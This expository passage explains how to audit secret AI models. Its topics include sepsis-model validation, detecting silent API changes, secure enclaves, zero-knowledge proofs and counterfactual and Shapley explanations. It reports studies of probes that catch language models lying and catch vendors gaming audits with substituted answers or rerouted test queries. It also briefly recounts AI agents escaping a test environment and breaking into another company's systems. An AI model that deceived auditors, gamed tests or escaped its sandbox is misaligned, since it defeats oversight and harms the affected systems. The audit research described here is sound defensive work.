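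Predictions are easier to check. Suppose the second firm's model for predicting early sales gave each of 500 clients a 10 percent chance of selling. The firm should expect about 50 early sales, give or take 13. If 85 clients sold, the firm can tell that the model is underestimating the risk, even without seeing how it works.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented check of this kind was of a secret model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes.

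Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients, which they could do without the code. They used records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent.

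The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12 percent, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one who had it. Of these 843 correct alerts, only 183 were for patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

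Epic's calculations were correct. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores recorded after a doctor had intervened.

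Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of this version and got an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

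Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could train further on their own patients, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits at four health systems and reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But even with the new version, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The score at which the model caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

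Two other studies tested the second version without showing its scores to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions of sepsis to 198,494 visits.

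| Study | What the researchers counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | Each patient's highest score | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Scores throughout the stay, against sepsis in the next eight hours | 0.62 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition behind Medicare's quality reports | 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition most common in research | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition for public health statistics | 0.85 |
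| Dutta and colleagues | Research definition, only scores before the first lactate test | 0.75 |

Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the last row comes closer to measuring what the model adds to their judgement. There were about six false alerts for every true one when counted per patient, and 24 when counted per prediction. The second figure would matter more to a nurse who has to answer every alert.

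A vendor with this much choice can report a flattering number without lying. Before testing, the institution should write down which outcome counts, whether to count people or predictions, and how early a warning must come to be useful. It should then test the model on its own cases, as Wong, Currey and colleagues also recommend, because the four health systems got quite different results from the same product.

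### When the advice changes the outcome

Outcomes are harder to interpret once people act on the advice. Suppose the early-sale model flags 100 clients, of whom 60 would have had to sell. Their advisers move money into cash in time, and only 20 sell. The model's success rate then appears to be 20 percent instead of 60, and the firm might drop a model that helped 40 clients avoid selling at a bad time. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such actions confounding medical interventions when clinicians take them.

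The error can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the research definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results. They were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, and the hospitals already had alerts from the old one.

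The cleanest solution is to run the model for a few months before anyone sees its output. Once the model is in use, the firm could hide the output for a random sample of clients and compare the two groups, but only where it has no good reason to think that hiding the output would harm them. Withholding a warning about a large loss, for example, would be hard to defend. When hiding the output is not justified, the firm can compare its results with those from the years before the model, though a change in the market may explain the difference.

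### Answers that vary between runs

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is deliberate. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at the lowest temperature, answers can vary with the hardware that handles the request and the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

A difference within one pair of profiles may therefore be noise. Suppose that the recommendation for the same client varies with a standard deviation of six percentage points, and the firm wants to detect an average effect of two points from changing the gender. With the same significance level and power as before, it needs

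*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 6² / 2² ≈ 141 pairs.

It should spread these over 141 different clients rather than run one client 141 times, because it wants to know about clients in general. It should also run some profiles ten times each. If one client gets anything from 50 to 75 percent depending on the run, the advice is unreliable for that client even if the average is sensible.

The wording of the test prompts also matters. Results from Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that testing with a finance specialist's tidy prompts could miss most of what happens when clients write their own. If clients or advisers type freely, the test set should describe the same case in several ways, including some with spelling mistakes, missing details and irrelevant worries. If the firm's software fills in a fixed template, the auditor should use that template and test the free-text boxes separately.

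### Has the vendor changed the model?

A vendor can change the model or how it runs without changing the version number, so the firm needs a test set it can rerun. It might choose 200 profiles, most based on real clients, with some near the age and savings levels where mistakes would do the most harm. For each run, it should keep the exact inputs, settings, date, stated version and every answer.

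The firm can then use a permutation test to decide whether the answers have changed by more than chance would explain. For one client, the model recommended 70, 70 and 65 percent in January and 55, 60 and 55 percent in June. If nothing had changed, any three of the six answers would be equally likely to be January's. Of the 20 ways to choose three answers from six, only two put all the high answers on one date and all the low ones on the other. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, is therefore 2/20, or 10 percent. With five answers on each date, separated just as completely, it would be 2/252, or 0.8 percent.

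For the whole test set, software shuffles the dates within each client thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data differ as much as the real data. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a related test to check whether companies that rented out Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had published. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically had about a 77 percent chance of detecting alterations such as compression to save costs. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services, for less than a dollar each. A secret model has no published copy to compare it with, but a firm can compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

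Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A firm that tests every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that risk, it can require a p-value below about 0.1 percent each week, or use a method designed for repeated checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 very short requests every few hours and accumulates the evidence over time. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model version or compressed weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight change in temperature.

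Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though none among the 19 OpenAI services. Two of the companies the researchers contacted replied that they could not share details. The method costs cents a year, but it requires the probabilities a model assigned to possible next words, and only 23 percent of the services surveyed would return them.

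A later method needs only the text of a model's answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which word is more likely. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

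Some alarms are harmless. A switch to new hardware, for example, can trigger one without affecting any client. After an alarm, the firm should therefore check whether the recommendations moved by more than the five points in its contract, and whether the model still passes the tests of bounds, rules and groups. Missing a change that matters is the greater danger. A model could answer very short prompts as before but treat clients near retirement differently than before, so the firm needs its own profiles as well as a general monitor.

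A dishonest vendor might also recognise test queries and send them to a better model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The firm should keep some of its test profiles secret from the vendor. If the contract allows, it should send a few through the live system as well as the test environment, with safeguards so that nobody mistakes them for real clients.

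### Legal obstacles to outside testing

The firm can negotiate a right to test, but journalists, researchers and consumer groups usually can't, and they may have to agree to terms of service that forbid automated queries or fake accounts. Consumer Reports' *New Paper*, a summary of its report on legal barriers to auditing, lists contract terms, copyright and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the obstacles. Fear of the Act, the main American law against hacking, has discouraged some researchers from testing algorithms at all.

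American courts have reduced the risk that researchers will be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for breaking a site's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge concluded that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search. Neither decision prevents a vendor from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract, and a small organisation may abandon a test because it cannot afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it would win.

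Consumer Reports therefore recommends safe harbours, rules that protect people who test in good faith from legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Vendors can fairly object that a rival might pose as a researcher to copy the model, or that a careless test might expose personal data. A query limit like the one for the firm's test environment, and a ban on collecting other people's data, would deal with much of this. A voluntary promise is still weak protection if the vendor decides who acted in good faith, so it would be better for an independent body to decide.

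Clients can avoid some of these problems by pooling the recommendations they have received. This requires no fake accounts, and each client shares their own data. People who are unhappy with their advice will probably be more likely to volunteer, so the group could not calculate a reliable error rate from their cases. But if twenty clients close to retirement all had 70 percent or more in shares, a supervisor would have good reason to ask the firm for its full records.

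## When answers alone are not enough: inspection under confidentiality

The firm cannot answer some questions about the share model, however many test clients it runs. It may want to know whether the vendor's engineers had already noticed the problem with clients over 60, or whether the copy in the test environment is the one that advises real clients. Answering these questions requires material that the vendor keeps secret, but the firm need not see it. An expert, a regulator or a sealed computer can examine the material and give the firm only the findings.

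### Three views of black-box audits

Researchers and auditors disagree about how often inspection is necessary. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter and tends to miss rare failures. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the output furthest in a harmful direction, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has abilities its developer tried to remove.

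Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it did or didn't. Finding no trace in the model's activations of whether a user was conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues mostly have in mind large general-purpose models, where one rare failure could do a lot of damage.

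Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum, mainly for compliance audits. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year. The same training data or design can produce many different models, so auditors need to see the finished model's answers to be certain how it behaves. But those answers don't show what the developers intended. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify that choice.

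Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, replied to Casper and colleagues in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil's audits use all the historical records available, so they show how a system treated actual people. O'Neil thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have an incentive to look for repairable faults. O'Neil is describing audits of systems already in use that may treat some group badly, often done for regulators that can insist on seeing a company's records.

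Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an audit is for. With O'Neil's approach, the advisory firm can learn most of what it needs to know from records it already has. The approach is weaker on events those records do not cover, such as a crash.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho provided measurements relevant to this dispute in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). For each of three audit tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that acts as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it got, and its size, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, the successive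 stages of calculation inside the model, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer who reports the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
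| Detect lies by a language model | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

(A classifier sorts cases into classes, here two. The B stands for billions of parameters.)

The answers alone were nearly enough to estimate the gap between groups. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points once the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the answers. A vendor that refuses to show its model's internals could offer the firm more queries instead, and the firm would lose little on this question.

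The results of the second task were very different. The simulated developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input, chosen so that the answer was the opposite of the true one but looked just as confident. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one.

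With the answers alone, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The total is about 0.69, so even with access to every layer the probe would rank roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Audited parties can game tests, and this result suggests that clean answers are poor evidence that they haven't. The firm is a little better off than the probe, which assessed each response on its own, because the firm can still see that a reported percentage breaks a client's loss limit, whoever or whatever produced it.

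For the third task, a reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probes scored between 0.78 (Mistral) and 0.91 (Gemma) from the text alone. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less, though Mistral kept improving. The probes scored slightly higher with 100 replies and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 replies and one layer, they scored 0.98. A vendor might agree to reveal one layer even if it would never hand over the whole model.

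The next test used kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. More training examples often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor who reports finding no deception should therefore name the kinds of lie on which the detector has worked.

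The first two tasks used artificial classifiers with only five inputs, and a more skilled auditor might do better than these probes. Goyal and colleagues also tested access only as far as the hidden layers, not what an auditor gains from training data, documents or the ability to retrain the model. Much of Casper and colleagues' case depends on those other kinds of access.

### An independent expert under a non-disclosure agreement

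Hiring an expert is the simplest way to inspect a model without publishing anything. The firm writes down its questions and agrees with the vendor on an expert who has no financial stake in the vendor. The expert signs a non-disclosure agreement with penalties for a leak. The vendor supplies documents, its own test logs and time with its engineers, and the expert repeats a sample of the vendor's tests to confirm that they happened as described. The vendor may correct factual errors in the draft and mark secret passages, and the firm receives the conclusions. The firm could learn, for example, whether the vendor had ever tested version 4 on people over 60, without seeing the log.

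*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, gives a very rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit. Answering a few narrow questions about the share model should cost far less, but perhaps still more than a firm with a €100,000 licence wants to pay alone. If twenty customers of the same vendor split the cost of a $300,000 audit, each would pay $15,000.

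The firm has to trust that the expert is competent and that the vendor has handed over everything relevant, while the vendor has to trust the expert to keep the material confidential. Financial auditors have long worked under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues suggest that a vendor's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than outside experts, since rivals regularly try to recruit them.

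The expert also has secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that many proposals for secure audits protect only the model's owner. A vendor that sees the expert's test cases can prepare for them next time, so the agreement should forbid the vendor from keeping them or training on them.

### A secure room or a secure enclave

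If the expert needs the weights, the vendor can have the expert examine them on its premises. The expert works on the vendor's computers, cannot copy anything, and leaves with findings that the vendor has checked for secrets. There is precedent for on-site inspection in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with more than 300 inspectors. The main burden on both sides is staff time. The expert can run almost any analysis, but because the vendor controls the building and the machines, it could watch the tests or load a different version of the model.

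The expert could also write the tests using a mock model, and the vendor could then run them on the real one. This saves the expert a trip, but in the version that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the vendor has to read and approve all the test code.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI audits that works as follows:

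1. The enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key.
2. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and the vendor and the auditor each check it.
3. The vendor sends the model and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted.
4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the tests and releases only the overall result.
5. It signs the result together with digital fingerprints of the model and the tests, and publishes them in a log.

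A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The audit hides the tests from the vendor and the weights from the auditor. If the vendor later serves customers from an enclave too, each answer can carry a signed statement that it came from the audited model. The firm could then check whether its advisers use the version that passed.

The prototype ran a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. If the share model were a language model of that size, testing 3,000 invented clients at 200 tokens each would have cost about $35 and taken nearly four days. Newer graphics chips also have enclaves, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters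 and near zero for one with 70 billion. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model, so an audit of a compressed copy may misjudge the product on sale.

Everyone still has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, because it holds the keys that sign the statements. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the audit on hardware from different makers makes a forged result less likely, but it also creates more places where the model could leak.

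Enclaves for audits are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems not in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar design for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. It cites a Microsoft service that already runs language models in enclaves and publishes which versions of the models and their standing instructions it has approved.

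### Inspection by a regulator

A regulator can demand material that the vendor would refuse to show a customer. The firm or a client reports a suspicion, ideally with evidence such as recommendations pooled by several clients. If the regulator takes the case, it asks the firm for its records and, if its powers allow, asks the vendor for documents or access. Its staff examine this material under a legal duty of secrecy, and the regulator then orders changes, imposes a penalty or closes the case. Courts can also order inspections in a lawsuit, usually of source code.

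The firm pays no fee for this, but the regulator decides whether to investigate, how long to take and how much to reveal, and it may find fault with the firm before it finds any with the vendor. The law also limits what the regulator can ask for. European data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate, and California's privacy law states that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to disclose trade secrets, as Cen and Alur note.

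Anyone who relies on the outcome has to trust the regulator's technical skill. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise and capacity to keep up with the leading AI companies. A regulator can make up for some of this shortfall in expertise and capacity by appointing an outside expert or requiring the vendor to use an enclave.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

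Cryptography can let an auditor check some claims about a model without seeing its weights. The vendor first gives the auditor a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. A suitably designed commitment reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the vendor from later passing off different weights as the ones used to compute it. The vendor can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about the weights.

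In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an audit built this way. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the difference in a model's error between two groups, and which values are acceptable. The vendor commits to its weights, and only then the auditor picks the test cases. The vendor runs them and returns the result with a proof, which the auditor's computer can check in less than half a second. The vendor cannot tune the model to the test cases because it sees them only after committing to the weights.

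Such a proof establishes that the committed weights produce this result from these inputs. It does not establish which data the vendor trained on. It also does not show that advisers use the committed model, unless the vendor proves the live answers too. The vendor sees the test cases. A proof can confirm that the model recommended 80 percent for the client with €200,000, but it cannot show that 80 percent is good advice.

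Most of these systems apply the proof to a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg (2026) found in *Sable* that the converted copy of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. The proof covers exactly what the customer gets only if the vendor sells the converted copy.

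Until recently, these proofs were practical only for small models. The system in *ZKTorch* (2025) could handle various image, speech and language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model that size. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a tiny model, which may be closer in size to many advisory tools. The largest model proved so far has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve proved that model's answers on a single graphics chip while hiding the weights.

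| System | Parameters | Proving time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 | 14 seconds | Tiny model |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | One run of the model |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Main operations only |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Main operations only |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, checks one output token per proof |

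If the share model were as small as the one in *Jolt Atlas*, a laptop could prove all 20,000 of a year's recommendations in about 78 hours. With Sable and a 32-billion-parameter model, proving them would cost about $1,280, at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the firm would reach in a year. A vendor with a secret model needs a system that hides the weights, and such systems are still slow. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs to process the same input.

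Checking only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on models with up to 70 billion parameters, though the largest test was a single run. Song's own design checks samples of what the vendor's servers computed, so it needs no converted copy. At its default setting, however, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10 percent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. A buyer who hears that a vendor's answers are "cryptographically verified" should ask what fraction of the computation the vendor could skip and still pass.

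Anyone relying on this method must still trust the cryptography and some very new software. Anthropic's researchers proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but they have only tested the programs that carry it out.

### What makes an inspection worth having

In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the only outside investigation, by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The report may be accurate on all seven questions, but if it doesn't mention a problem outside them, readers can't take that as evidence that the problem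 didn't exist.

Brundage and colleagues propose better terms, along with four levels of assurance that let readers see how much an auditor checked.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries and some documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says |
| Moderate | Months | Some internals, test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
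| High | Years | All models, training data and decisions | Several million a year | That the monitoring works |
| Very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced visits | Several million a year | That nobody has invented a new way to cheat |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately and the top two were not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, which is a reason to be a bit cautious about how much auditing they recommend. Their terms are still useful for a much smaller inspection.

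The auditor should be free to follow up unexpected findings, and the report should list what it left out and why. An expert checking the share model's results for older clients who notices that the model ignores debts should be able to report it. The time allowed has to fit the question, since three days may be enough to read a test log but not to reproduce the tests. The auditor also needs the right to query the version customers use, with its real settings, because a different filter or standing instruction can change the answers even when the weights are the same. The findings should lapse when the vendor makes a material change.

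Redaction is harder, since the vendor has a legitimate interest in it but is also obviously tempted to abuse it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair, and sending disputes to arbitration. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The firm would likewise treat a refusal to discuss clients over 60 as a sign that the results are bad.

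The auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but even then, an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and Brundage and colleagues wanted alternatives by the end of 2026. The share model's customers could choose the auditor and split the fee, which would remove the vendor's leverage.

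### Which question needs which access

For each question, the firm should choose the least access at which a false answer from the vendor would be likely to show.

| Question | Access needed | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Do women and men get different advice? | Many queries, or records of past advice | The firm's own tests |
| Do advisers use the version that passed the tests? | A fingerprint of the weights, or a commitment to them, tied to live answers | Enclave or zero-knowledge proof |
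| Which people did the vendor train and test the model on? | Training records and test logs | Expert under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Did the vendor know about a fault and keep selling? | Internal messages, test results and interviews | Regulator or court; an expert if the vendor cooperates |
| Could a rare input produce dangerous advice? | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | Expert in a secure room |
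| Is a chatbot lying to clients? | The replies and at least one hidden layer | Expert in a secure room, or an enclave |

Before paying for any of this, the firm should ask what it would do differently after each possible finding. If its own files already show that the model gives many clients over 60 unsuitable advice, the firm can stop using the model for that age group today, whatever the cause. An inspection becomes worth the money when the vendor says it has fixed the fault and wants the firm to resume using the model for those clients.

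## What an explanation can and cannot establish

An inspector's report goes to the firm and perhaps a regulator, while the 61-year-old client is more likely to get a short explanation, such as "The model recommended 70 percent in shares because you answered that you could accept large losses." If the client gave that answer and it led to the recommendation, the explanation is accurate. But 70 percent could still be far too much for someone who retires in four years.

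### Explaining advice and justifying it

The vendor can explain how the model works in general by listing its inputs, its training data and the type of statistical method. Explaining why it recommended 70 percent for this client rather than 50 requires finding out which of the client's details led to that figure. Neither explanation shows that 70 percent is good advice. That depends on the client's pension, debts and ability to bear a loss, and on what happened to similar clients who followed such advice. The firm needs this evidence before it acts, and can often get it without any explanation of the model or its output. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

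Explanations are more useful for finding faults in advice than for confirming that it is right. Suppose a client plans to retire in 2030. If the explanation gives the year as 2040, the adviser knows that someone entered the wrong year. If the year is correct, the adviser has ruled out only that mistake. An explanation can also show that the model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a postcode.

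### The smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation states which change in a person's data would have changed the output. Ideally, it is the smallest such change. If *f* is the model, *x* the client's details and *y*′ a different output, the task is to find details *x*′ that

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) while *f*(*x*′) = *y*′,

where *d* measures how far apart two sets of details are. As its title suggests, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this as a way to explain decisions without revealing the model's internals. The firm can search for such changes by sending variations of a client's profile through the test environment.

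Suppose the 61-year-old client chose the highest of five answers to a question about losses. The adviser finds that the recommendation would fall from 70 to 50 percent if the client were retiring in two years instead of four, or if the client had chosen the fourth answer instead of the fifth. Both explanations are true, and each changes only one input. To decide which change is smaller, someone has to compare two years with one step on a questionnaire.

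One way to compare the changes is to divide each by how much that input typically varies among clients. If years to retirement typically vary by 8 and answers by 2, the distances are 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/2 = 0.5, so the retirement date is the smaller change. If the comparison includes only clients over 55, whose years to retirement typically vary by 2, the retirement date's distance rises to 1 and the questionnaire becomes the smaller change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls the choice of distance a key challenge, because inputs rarely share a meaningful scale.

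A vendor that gives only one counterfactual can therefore choose the one that suits it. The 2017 paper recommends giving several in many situations and considering what the person can change. It also warns that changing one factor alone may be unrealistic, since a higher income may require a different career. For the share model, another drawback of the questionnaire counterfactual is that it tells the client which box to tick for a different result, revealing scoring that the vendor had a fair reason to keep from clients.

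The firm needs only one query to confirm that a stated change alters the output, provided the model gives consistent answers. Confirming that no smaller change would do so is harder. If the model has 10 inputs with 20 possible values each, there are 190 ways to change one input and 16,245 ways to change two.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

Shapley attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. It applies a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it, with inputs in place of people. Software adds the client's details one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each detail changes the output. Before adding a detail, the software uses other clients' values for it.

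For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the software has only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the output.

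Imagine a model that approves a client for a risky fund only if the client has savings above €100,000 and at least ten years until retirement. Let *v* be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and assume that the values the software fills in never meet either condition. The client meets both conditions. If the software adds savings first, nothing changes until it adds the retirement date, which gets all the credit. In the other order, savings gets all the credit. Each input's average is

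½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

An explanation can give two reasons half the credit each even when removing either one would reverse the result. An adviser might wrongly infer from the equal shares that one reason would still count for something without the other. A model that works quite differently can also produce the same shares.

| Rule for approval | Share for each input if both conditions hold | Effect of removing one |
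|---|---|---|
| Both conditions must hold | ½ | Yes becomes no |
| Either condition is enough | ½ | None |

So the client cannot tell from the shares what would have happened if one fact had been different. To find out, the adviser needs to change that fact and run the case again.

The shares also depend on the comparison group, because they add up to the gap between the client's output and that group's average. Suppose the model recommends 70 percent for the client, and the average recommendation is 50 percent for all clients and 40 percent for those over 60. The shares add up to 20 points in the comparison with all clients and 30 points in the comparison with those over 60. Both totals are correct, so whoever provides the explanation should say which group they used.

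Calculating exact shares takes many queries. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, and filling in the omitted inputs with values from 100 other clients would take roughly 100,000 queries. Most software therefore tests only a sample, so a second run can produce somewhat different shares.

### When explanations disagree or hide the cause

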